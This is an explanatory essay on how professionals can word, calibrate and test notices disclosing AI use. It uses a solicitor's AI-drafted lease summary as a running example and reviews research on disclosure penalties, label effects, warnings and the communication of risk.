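An experiment in *The Effects of Temporal Contiguity and Expertise on Acquisition of Tactical Movements* gave 20 novices and 17 experts the same material in five formats and tested their recall with pictures. Novices remembered most when all parts of the presentation appeared at once. When the parts appeared one after another, novices did better with small steps than with large ones. The differences between formats depended on expertise, *F*(4,140) = 13.28, *p* < 0.001, and this interaction accounted for about 27% of the variation that the other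 factors left over. The interaction is evidence that one format does not serve both groups equally well, but it does not by itself show that formats that work better for novices work worse for experts.

The broader evidence for a reversal is fairly good. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, reports a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) that combined 176 results from 60 studies. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with more knowledge did better with less, by 0.428. If the scores follow a bell curve, a novice with more support would outscore a novice with less about 64% of the time, and an expert with less support would outscore one with more about 62% of the time.

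The eLearning Coach, a website for course designers, concludes from the difference between those figures that helping novices matters more than withholding help from experts. The difference is small, though. If learning were the only concern, fuller guidance would be better whenever the chance of facing a novice was above 46% (0.428 divided by the sum of the two effects). But a notice about a lease affects more than learning, and a tenant who gets too little help stands to lose far more than a lawyer who gets too much.

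This research is a limited guide to disclosure because it measures learning, not whether people catch mistakes in a document. "Expertise" in these studies also means narrow knowledge of the task, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out, so the results do not show that a distinguished lawyer needs less help with an AI summary. Some studies found no reversal. According to *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples*, this may be partly because researchers split participants at the midpoint of a test, which puts people with nearly equal scores into opposite groups. A solicitor who sorts clients into "sophisticated" and "unsophisticated" can likewise separate clients who know almost the same amount.

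### Simple and detailed labels

In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested simple and detailed AI disclosure on 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan, China, randomly assigned to three groups. Each student looked at 12 pieces of AI-generated content while a camera tracked their eyes. Six were replies by AI accounts to social media posts, and six were news posts with AI-generated pictures.

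The control group saw no labels, and a second group saw simple ones, such as "Image is AI-generated". The third saw longer labels, with an explanation that the AI had learned from a large number of images and a request to "carefully discern". For the replies, the longer text appeared only when students moved the cursor over the label.

| Average time spent looking (milliseconds) | No label | Simple label | Detailed label |
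|---|---|---|---|
| AI replies | 1,702 | 1,347 | 1,166 |
| News posts with AI pictures | 2,517 | 2,809 | 2,259 |

Compared with no label, the simple label made students look at the news posts for longer, and the detailed label made them look for less time. The simple label also lowered trust in the content of the news posts by 0.55 points, and the detailed label significantly reduced willingness to share the news. On the replies, the simple label raised trust in the account by 0.65 points and willingness to interact by 0.84.

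The abstract reports that light internet users gained most from simple labels and that heavy users gained more from detailed ones. This comes from the 54 students with valid questionnaires. If *t* is a student's position on the scale of weekly internet time, the fitted effect of each label on general trust in AI, compared with no label, is

simple: 6.05 − 1.87*t*  detailed: 1.31 − 0.48*t*

The two effects on trust are equal at *t* ≈ 3.4, where both are about −0.34. Above that point, among heavy users, the detailed label reduces trust less than the simple one, but both reduce it compared with no label. The result for technical proficiency, a questionnaire score for how well students understand and use AI, is more encouraging. At *t* ≈ 3.4, the detailed label raises that score by about 0.52 and the simple one by only 0.07.

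These estimates are shaky. The model used ten predictors for 54 students, and its adjusted *R*² for trust was −0.058, so it explained no more than random predictors would be expected to. Chen and colleagues also ran it on thirteen overlapping outcomes, which makes some chance findings likely. They measured students' trust but not whether students judged the content correctly, so a label that raised trust could have made their reliance on the content less appropriate.

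For professionals, the experiment is best read as a reason to test notices on people with different levels of experience. It doesn't justify always giving beginners simple labels. The tenant needs a short notice that includes an instruction, but neither of the picture labels told students how to check anything.

### How to find out, and how to get it wrong

The most direct way to judge what recipients know is to ask them questions about the task. "Which clause would you use to leave early?" shows whether the person can find the answer, while "Are you comfortable with leases?" invites a yes. To judge what the person knows about AI, the solicitor might ask what kind of mistake they would expect in an AI summary. Someone who mentions wrong figures but not missing clauses should get the warning about clause 14.

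The solicitor should ask before sending the summary, because a fluent summary could make the tenant less willing to say "I don't know". AI advice had that effect in the experiment on declining to answer.

The recipient's past decisions also help show what they know, but only if those decisions were of the same kind. A person who has bought three houses may never have needed a break clause. Experience teaches people little if they never discover their mistakes, so a tenant who has signed five leases without trouble may never have tried to leave early. The American legal profession's factors for judging a client's experience raise similar questions.

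Advice can make up for missing knowledge if the adviser is independent and examines the document. A letting agent working for the landlord doesn't count, and neither does a friend with a law degree who hasn't seen the lease. An adviser who runs the lease through the same AI model may well miss the same thing, so the solicitor should ask how the adviser will check.

Asking recipients whether they need a notice can be worthwhile. In the first lease example, the notice costs £128 and saves £600. Suppose it costs £128 for every recipient but saves £600 only for those who would otherwise have missed the error. Sending it to everyone is then worthwhile if more than 21% of recipients need it. If half need it, sending it to everyone gains an average of £172 per recipient, while asking first and sending it only to those who need it gains £236 before the cost of asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile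 if it costs less than £64 per recipient.

That assumes people answer accurately. If more than about 27% of the people who need the notice say they don't, asking does worse than sending it to everyone, even if asking is free. Overconfident recipients are therefore a serious problem for calibrated disclosure, which is a good reason to ask for the clause instead of a self-assessment.

Wealth, job titles and schooling are unreliable signs of what a recipient knows and can check, though they are easy to see and a professional can record them without an awkward conversation. Investment rules already use wealth as a threshold, but someone who can afford a lawyer may still be unable to read a lease. "Doctor" on a tenancy form may mean a surgeon or a historian, and neither has necessarily studied property law. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, schooling didn't clearly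 lead to better checking.

Stereotypes are worse because the person being judged often can't see or correct them. A solicitor might assume an older tenant knows nothing about AI, or a tenant with a foreign accent can't follow a clause. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in the labels' effects by gender or school year, though a sample that small could easily miss one. Asking everyone the same questions and writing down the answers makes such assumptions easier to catch. So does offering the fuller notice to anyone who wants it, whatever they answered.

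When the solicitor can't ask readers what they know, perhaps because the summary will go on a website, it is better to write for the least knowledgeable person likely to rely on it, because the company's lawyers can skip a sentence they don't need.

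## Foreseeing what a notice does to trust and belief

A notice can lower trust in the person who did the work, change what people believe about the work itself, or do neither. Nobody has measured *r*, the chance that a notice leads a tenant to reject a sound lease summary, but many experiments have recorded how people react when they learn that AI had a part in something.

### The disclosure penalty

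In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which had more than 5,000 participants in total, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who did not. Participants judged professors, analysts, supervisors, creative workers and an investment fund, among others. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of some of these effects. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

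Trust fell even when the notice used softer wording, saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a rule requiring everyone to disclose would not protect the solicitor from this loss of trust.

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) they divide it into three perceptions. Typicality is whether people normally do the work this way, commitment is whether the person put in effort and took responsibility, and authenticity is whether the result reflects the person's own judgement. In their example, a human resources manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may feel that she has broken with normal hiring practice and avoided making the judgement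 herself, even if the shortlist is good.

The researchers first looked for these concerns in written interviews, then tested them in an experiment with a fictional scenario. Disclosure lowered perceived typicality, commitment and authenticity in sequence, and trust fell with them. The experiment varied the disclosure but only measured the perceptions, so the order in which the perceptions influence each other is less certain than the fall in trust.

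People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate reacted less strongly, but they still trusted the discloser less. The programmers in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* showed no detectable penalty, perhaps because almost all of them used AI for the same work. Typicality concerns whether people regard AI use as normal in a particular job, which is different from liking AI. A solicitor who discloses AI use to a software engineer may therefore still lose some trust, because the engineer may expect lawyers to read leases themselves.

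### The cost of getting caught

Trust fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example by running the work through an AI detector. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. As advice on protecting a reputation, this leaves out how often people get caught. If disclosure lowers trust by *D* and exposure lowers it by *E*, silence loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below *D*/*E*. If exposure lowered trust 1.5 times as much as disclosure, a solicitor who cared only about reputation would do better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above two in three. The better reasons for telling the tenant are honesty and the tenant's interests.

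Readers are poor at judging whether AI helped write a text. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 33 people with machine-learning training whether the abstract of a research paper came from a human, an AI model, or a human whose text an AI model had edited. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, about 36%, when guessing would get 33%. They suspected some AI involvement in only 13 of the 33 abstracts that an AI model had written from scratch, but in 18 of the 32 that humans had written, so saying nothing about AI does not protect a writer who used none from suspicion.

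Exposure is more likely to come from a colleague, a software log or a machine-readable mark, and the marking duty in Article 50 will probably make it more common.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing what happens when readers discover AI's part late. In its experiment, 261 people in Japan read texts such as a news report, a diary entry and a letter to a friend in hospital, and rated the author. They were then told that AI had generated or edited a given share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and rated the author again. Whatever share they were told, an AI model had written all the texts, with light human correction.

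Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, care and likability fell, and fell further as AI's stated share rose. Trustworthiness fell most for personal messages. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it. People with more AI knowledge lowered their ratings less. Asking the same questions twice probably exaggerates the change, because it suggests to participants that their answers should differ. Still, the results suggest that a solicitor who apologises to a client for a mistake has more to lose by using AI for the letter than for the lease summary.

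### Good writing and a good name

Good work may not be enough to overcome the penalty for disclosing AI use. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Everyone judged the same poems and stories, but some believed that an AI model had written them. According to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, this belief lowered ratings by 6.2% on average.

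The researchers tried to shrink the penalty by changing the narrator, replacing human characters with animals, aliens and robots, having people read an article about AI's abilities, and giving the AI a name and a personality. None of these changes had a consistent effect. They also used prize-winning short stories from a magazine's competitions. Readers who thought an AI model had written the story rated its appeal 0.393 points lower than readers who thought a person had. The drop was 0.390 when readers thought a person had written it with an AI model, so mentioning the human contribution barely reduced the penalty.

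Perceived authenticity accounted for the drop in every experiment that measured it. The result is therefore a weak guide to professional work, because people may read a story partly to hear from another person, while the tenant reads the summary to find out how to leave the flat. Raj also told PsyPost, in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments can't be used to judge the quality of AI writing, because the text never changed.

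A strong reputation doesn't seem to help much when people disclose that they used AI. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment in which people heard a short piece of music from a video game. Some thought the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others thought a first-year music student had. Learning that the composer had collaborated with AI damaged both reputations. Listeners did assume that Zimmer had relied less on the AI, so his name affected how much credit he received.

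In a second experiment, people judged an advertising employee with a reputation for creativity. Disclosing AI use hurt that reputation, while saying that the employee avoided AI on principle helped it no more than not mentioning AI. Participants in a study by Nakano and colleagues did praise writers after hearing that their text was entirely human, but they had just been rating the text and were waiting to learn its origin. A firm that advertises "no AI" to its clients probably can't count on a reward.

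### Why there is no single size of effect

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments, with 76,142 participants, on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people responded somewhat worse to AI than to a human alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a person who gets the AI version will respond less favourably than a person who gets the human version about 56% of the time.

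The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so there is little doubt that the average is negative. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study of the same kind would fall, is far wider, from −1.20 to 0.78. It is wide because the true effects differ between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. More studies would make the estimate of the average more precise but would hardly narrow the prediction interval.

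If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of settings would have an effect above zero, meaning people respond better to the AI version. In 28% of settings, the effect would be worse than −0.5, more than twice the average. Anyone who expects a notice to reduce trust by a fixed amount will therefore be wrong in most settings, sometimes even about the direction.

Zehnle and colleagues' analysis also breaks the average down.

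| Results in the meta-analysis | Average effect |
|---|---|
| AI acts largely on its own | −0.28 |
| AI has a limited role | −0.05 (not significant) |
| The alternative is a human expert | −0.27 |
| The alternative is a human non-expert | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 |
| Health care | −0.19 (not significant) |
| 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 |
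| Each person saw both versions | −0.38 |
| Each person saw one version | −0.19 |

The lease summary is legal work, where the average penalty is large, but the AI has a limited role in it, and the average penalty for limited roles is almost zero. Each average covers one factor alone, so they don't settle whether the field or the AI's role matters more. The legal average also rests on only 28 results. Raj and colleagues found that a human co-author made no difference to the penalty. This seems to contradict the result for limited roles, but they studied stories, and most of the experiments behind these averages concern more practical tasks.

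The decline over time is encouraging for people who disclose AI use, but the studies stop at 2023, before AI became routine in professional work, and many examined AI that replaced a person. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings. Raj and colleagues found no such decline between March 2023 and June 2024. The amount of detail in a notice also matters, and *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that not every AI notice on news articles lowers trust.

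### When a notice helps

Akpinar and colleagues also told 36 readers who or what had written each abstract, and compared their ratings with those of the readers who had to guess. Average trust, on a scale from −2 to +2, was as follows.

| Abstract | Readers had to guess | Readers were told |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a human, edited by an AI model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
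| Written by an AI model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Transparency raised trust in abstracts that a human had at least drafted. For abstracts written entirely by AI, the rise was only 0.03, which is too small to count as a gain, although the researchers conclude that transparency itself raised trust even in these.

Readers' comments suggest a reason. Those who had to guess looked for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing or a stiff tone, and some took a technical passage as proof that an expert wrote it. Those who knew the source wrote more about whether the abstract gave figures to support its conclusions. When readers saw all three versions side by side, 55% of those who knew the source preferred the edited one, while those who had to guess had no clear preference.

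The experiment was small, and its readers had all used AI models, so they resemble the company's lawyers more than the tenant. If the lawyers already suspect that AI was used, telling them exactly what it did in a notice can end the guessing and let them get on with reading the summary.

Ratings may also differ from what people do when they have money at stake. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* used a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another, who can return some of it or keep it all. In two online studies with 1,637 people, some participants could write the other player a message before the game. The studies found that AI-mediated messages can increase trust.

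PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports the opposite from five games in which more than 3,000 people also played for real money. In these games, an algorithm could make the choices that decided other people's earnings. This may explain the difference, because a player who uses AI to write a message still decides whether to return the money. The solicitor therefore has a reason to make clear that a person, not the AI, decided what advice to give.

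### Labels on true and false posts

People can trust an author less and still believe the text. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness* explains that an AI label might make a text less persuasive, because readers may prefer human writing, or more persuasive, because they may be impressed by the technology. The experiment gave about 1,500 Americans AI-generated messages on four policies, labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a human expert, or unlabelled. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants believed the labels, but the messages shifted views by almost 10 points with or without them.

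Those messages were policy arguments, and the experiment did not compare accurate messages with false ones. An experiment by Teng Lin and a co-author, Zhang, published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026, made that comparison, and its result is more worrying. ScienceBlog describes the study in *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*.

Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 rewrite articles from an official Chinese website that debunks rumours as posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Four of the posts were accurate and four were false, and all were about food safety and disease. Each of 433 participants read all eight and rated each one's credibility from 1 to 5. The survey software randomly decided whether a post carried a line of red text at the top reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

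The label made accurate posts less credible, by 0.21 points, and false posts more credible. False posts gained about 0.71 points on the most natural reading of the published coefficients, which treats −0.922 as the interaction between the label and the type of post. On that reading, the label shrank the credibility gap between true and false posts by about 0.92 points, on a scale that spans only four points.

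People with negative attitudes to AI marked down the accurate posts more heavily. The label also raised their belief in the false food posts less than it did for other people. Caring more about the topic gave no consistent protection. Accounting for prior knowledge didn't change the result, but Lin and Zhang measured it with a single question, which isn't enough to conclude that experts are just as vulnerable.

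Lin and Zhang suggest that a label makes people think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible, and as cold, which makes a careful explanation less credible. A simpler possibility is that the label merely makes people less sure of their judgement. Both groups of ratings would then drift towards the middle, because the researchers had kept accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. That would still be harmful, since readers would be worse at telling true from false, but it would not mean that people believe something because AI wrote it.

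There are other reasons the result may not carry over to a solicitor's notice. The posts had no named author, and "detected" sounds more like exposure than disclosure. There were only eight posts, and the participants were Chinese internet users, who may be more favourable to AI than people elsewhere. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false.

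Lin and Zhang propose two changes, neither of which they tested. One is to pair the AI label with a warning such as "This information has not been independently verified; please interpret with caution". The other is to grade disclosure by risk and complexity. A single label might be enough for a brand's advertising, but scientific claims might need separate signals for whether the facts are right and whether the explanation is good.

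Grading by risk fits calibrated disclosure well. The warning suits a social media post that nobody has checked, but it would be false on a lease summary that the solicitor has compared with the lease. It also gives readers nothing specific to check. For professional work, a statement of who verified what would be more useful.

### Telling a loss of trust from a correction

A fall in trust does harm only if the work deserved the trust. Suppose 98 of every 100 summaries from the solicitor are sound, but tenants assume that all 100 are. A notice that lowers their estimate to 98 corrects it, while one that lowers it to 80 makes it less accurate than before.

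Most of the experiments on the disclosure penalty cannot separate these cases. Schilke and Reimann, Raj and colleagues, and Carnevale compared reactions with and without a notice, but did not compare those reactions with the quality of the work. When the work stays the same, the notice must have caused the lower rating, but that doesn't make the rating mistaken. A tenant who can't check a summary may sensibly treat the way it was made as evidence of its quality. Whether the tenant is right depends on how often such summaries are wrong.

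To find out, an experiment has to include both sound and faulty work and show each with and without the notice. Researchers can then separate general caution from the ability to tell good work from bad, which signal detection theory measures with

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of sound work that people accept, *F* is the share of faulty work they accept, and *z* converts a share into its position on a bell curve. A *d′* of zero means people accept faulty work as readily as sound work. The figures below are invented to show how two notices could both lower trust yet differ greatly in value.

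| Notice on the lease summary | Sound summaries accepted | Faulty summaries accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 0.80 |
| "AI was used" | 85% | 58% | 0.83 |
| "Compare the paragraph on leaving early with clause 14" | 93% | 40% | 1.73 |

The notice "AI was used" makes tenants more cautious about everything but hardly any better at spotting errors. With the other values from the first lease example, it prevents an average loss of £220 per tenant and costs £226, while the specific instruction prevents a loss of £400 and costs £69. A survey that measured only tenants' trust in the summary might find that both notices lowered it and miss the difference in benefit.

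Altay and Gilardi's experiments and Lin and Zhang's include both true and false items, so they can be read in this way. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, participants' belief fell in false headlines, which was a correction, but also in true ones, which was a loss. In Lin and Zhang's, the label did harm with both true and false items.

Researchers can also ask people for the probability that a piece of work is correct and compare the answers with the true rate. In a trust game, they can compare how much money players send to a partner who used AI with how much that partner returns. If the notice leads players to send less to partners who would have returned just as much, it has caused a loss. It helps to show each person only one version and to include a group that is told nothing about the work's origin, because their answers indicate what people assume by default.

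Experimenters usually have to plant errors, because at an error rate of 2% a hundred tenants would see only about two. Seeing errors more often may make participants more watchful than a tenant reading at home, so they probably catch a larger share of them than the *d* a solicitor should expect.

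## Writing the notice and testing it

By now the solicitor has decided that the AI's part in the lease summary matters, and has a fair idea of what the tenant and the company's lawyers can check. A notice reading "AI may have been used" would reflect none of this. The wording is easier to get right if the solicitor settles, in order, what the AI did, who reviewed the result, what could still be wrong, and what the recipient can do about it. Each answer narrows the next, because a careful review changes which errors are likely to remain, and those errors determine what is worth checking. Length, placement and timing come last because they depend on how much there is to say.

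### Settling the content

The solicitor needs an exact verb for what the AI did, such as "wrote" or "shortened", instead of "used". Writing that the firm "may" have used AI is worse, because the firm knows, or can find out, whether it did.

The solicitor should name the reviewer in the notice and state what that person compared with what. "Reviewed by our team" could mean only that someone corrected the punctuation. A warning does not replace the review. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe how a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

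The evidence, though thin, favours notices that are specific about what could still be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on how people handle false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students diagnose three cases and then read an opposing diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% of the time with a prominent one. They gave ChatGPT's opinion little weight even without a warning, so a warning could not have reduced it much. The trial's confidence interval is also wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds of changing a diagnosis.

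More specific descriptions seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments on three kinds of task in which people who learned where a particular AI system tended to fail became better at finding its errors and at deciding when to rely on it.

Naming a fault isn't always enough, though. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing a paragraph that an AI model had written for them. Some pop-ups warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs, and no version of the warning reliably changed that rate. The writers may not have minded the effect. The warnings also described only a general tendency, whereas the solicitor can show the tenant the specific sentence at fault.

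According to Blanchard and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, but explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A clause number in the notice's instruction works like a source, because the tenant then only has to read two passages side by side. An explanation of how the AI model summarises leases might only reassure them. The notice "AI may have been used" has none of the usual parts of an effective warning, which *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* lists as a signal word, a description of the hazard, its consequences and instructions.

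### How long it should be

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Pooja Prajod and colleagues tested how the amount of detail in an AI disclosure affects news readers. The 40 participants, recruited around a research campus, each read twelve short articles on politics and lifestyle over three sessions. ChatGPT had helped produce every article, either by making small changes to a published report or by writing a new article based on one.

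Nobody saw a notice in the first session. In the other two, one group saw a single line above each article, such as a statement that an AI tool had largely generated it. The other group saw a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, said that people had reviewed the article, mentioned the outlet's principles and gave an email address for reporting errors. Readers rated each article for fairness, bias and accuracy, and could spend a token to see its source. After each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

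| Average result | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Readers checked sources more with either kind of notice, but trust and subscriptions clearly fell only with the detailed ones. Even so, when the researchers showed people both versions, 22 preferred the detailed one and 11 preferred the single line.

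These preferences come from 34 people. The researchers excluded the other six because they hadn't noticed or read the notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. That may be the most useful result for anyone planning to rely on a notice alone.

The sample is too small to measure the size of any effect. Of the 34 participants, 16 saw one-line notices and 18 saw detailed ones. The lowest subscription rate, 22% (four of 18 people), followed detailed notices on articles that were mostly AI-written. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 45%, and one more subscriber would have raised the rate to 28%. The overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), and the fall in trust was significant only for lifestyle articles. Because the session without notices always came first, tiredness could also explain some of the change.

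The experiment also cannot identify which sentence lowered trust. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph mentioned structuring, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional AI use described rather than to the length of the notice. None of the articles contained planted errors, so it is also unclear whether the readers who lost trust were wrong to do so.

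A study of this size can show that more detail can lower trust, and that people may prefer a notice that makes them trust the work less. The rise in source-checking matters more to the solicitor, who would want a notice that got the tenant to open the lease. However, many readers said they had spent tokens because the topic interested them, and a few had only wanted to see how the tokens worked.

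A reasonable rule for length is to keep only the sentences that could change what the reader does. The readers valued the email address and the assurance of human review, so the notice would keep both. It could drop a sentence about the outlet's commitment to responsible innovation.

### Putting a number on the risk

If the firm knows how often its summaries are wrong, the solicitor can give the tenant a figure, but whether the tenant understands it depends partly on how it is expressed. Suppose 2% of summaries are faulty, as in the earlier illustration, and the firm runs an automatic check that flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. A tenant told that the check flagged their summary may well think the summary is 80% likely to be wrong.

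Natural frequencies, which are counts that all start from the same group of cases, make the right answer easier to see. Of 1,000 summaries, 20 are faulty and 980 are sound. The check flags 16 of the faulty ones and 98 of the sound ones, so 16 of the 114 flagged summaries are faulty, or about one in seven.

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved problems like this when given natural frequencies (counts), compared with 4% when given probabilities. Medical students also did better with counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, they got 45% of such problems right with natural frequencies and 7% with probabilities. Weber and colleagues found that many people who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities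 before calculating. The solicitor should therefore do the calculation for the reader and write "about one in seven".

When the figure is uncertain, a numerical range seems to reduce trust less than a vague sentence. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some also saw a sentence saying that the figure could be higher or lower. Across four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. If responses follow a bell curve, there is about a 65% chance that a reader who gets the sentence will trust the figure less than a reader who sees only the figure, compared with about 54% for the range.

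The word "estimated" alone did not make people think the figure was less certain. Readers could overlook the "may" in "AI may have been used" in the same way. In the researchers' test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, giving a range made an unemployment figure seem slightly less certain without significantly reducing trust in it.

These experiments were about official statistics, and other studies have had different results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* mentions one in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. Education may matter too. In focus groups described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a confidence interval on the benefits of breast screening confused women with less education and lowered their trust, while women with more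 education generally wanted patients to see it.

### Placement, timing and repetition

There is little good evidence on where to put a notice. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a school student's exploratory survey of 52 people, compared a disclaimer above the text, below it, in bold below it, and none at all. Position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, which suggests that the question could not have detected a difference.

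Without better evidence, the solicitor can decide where and when to give the notice from what the tenant has to do. They need to compare paragraph 6 of the summary with clause 14 of the lease, so the instruction belongs at the top of the summary, with a reminder beside paragraph 6. The tenant should get it with the lease, well before the signing. A notice sent a week before the lease would meet the standard of telling people at the first encounter, but the tenant couldn't act on it without the lease.

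People pay less attention to a warning when they see it repeatedly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. Redesigning the warning helps for a while. According to *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs*, the share of surveyed smokers in the United Kingdom who often noticed the warnings rose from 25.2% to 40.4% after the country introduced standardized packs with new warnings, then fell to 31.5%.

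People also learn from checks that find nothing. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains that a warning has less effect on people who have already taken the risk safely, and that the effect of an early warning may fade as safe experiences pile up. If 2% of summaries are faulty, a lawyer who carefully checks 20 of them has a 67% chance of finding no error and so having some reason to think the warning pointless.

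This hardly affects a tenant with one lease, but the company's lawyers may receive a summary every week. The solicitor could include the warning only for leases with unusual break clauses, and could also tell the lawyers what other clients' checks have found. Each report, such as "Clients found two missing conditions this quarter, both in break clauses", would give them new information and correct the impression that errors never happen.

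### One vague notice, rewritten twice

Here is "AI may have been used" rewritten for the tenant:

> Before you sign, compare clause 14 of the lease (leaving early) with paragraph 6 of this summary. An AI model wrote the summary. Helen Marsh, one of our solicitors, checked it against the lease and corrected it, but about 2 in 100 summaries made this way still leave out something serious. If the two passages don't match, or you aren't sure, phone Helen first.

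The version for the company's lawyers gives them different facts:

> [Model and version] drafted this summary from the lease of 3 March, without its schedules. H. Marsh compared clauses 1 to 20 with the summary. Nobody has checked the references to the schedules. In audits, 14 of 700 reviewed summaries (2.0%, 95% interval 1.2% to 3.3%) had serious omissions, mostly of conditions attached to break clauses.

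Both versions replace "may have been used" with a statement of what happened. The tenant's version opens with the instruction, although the solicitor decided on it last, because the tenant may stop reading after one sentence. The lawyers don't need to be told how to compare two clauses, and they can work out where to look from the missing schedules and the pattern of past omissions.

Helen Marsh's name appears in both notices because the tenant needs someone to phone and the lawyers need to know where her review stopped. The model's name and version would mean nothing to most tenants, but a lawyer who has seen that model drop conditions before can check for missing ones.

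The tenant gets a plain count because an interval might confuse them without changing what they should do. The lawyers get the interval and the number of summaries behind it, so they can judge how far to trust the 2%. The firm could add the error rate for summaries that solicitors write without AI, again out of 100.

The tenant's notice is nearly 70 words, much longer than the original, and Prajod and colleagues' results are a reason to test it against a shorter version. Simple and detailed labels also seem to affect different types of reader differently, so the firm should test each version on people like those who will receive it.

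### The layer that few people open

Layered disclosure, with the detail behind a link, seems to keep a notice short without losing the detail. Eight of the 11 readers who preferred one line in Prajod and colleagues' experiment suggested something like this. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) sketches six designs that the readers proposed, including an "i" button that opens a fuller notice and a single page on which a news outlet explains its use of AI. Prajod worries that readers will scroll past long notices while assuming that the outlet must be open about its methods.

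Very few people open the second layer of a notice. *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program* (Radin, Steinhubl and colleagues, 2018) describes a pregnancy app with short consent screens, each with a "learn more" option. Between 0.4% and 3.8% of people opened the longer text, depending on the topic, and they were more likely to do so for risks and privacy. A third of those who reached the comprehension quiz failed it, although some may only have been trying out the app.

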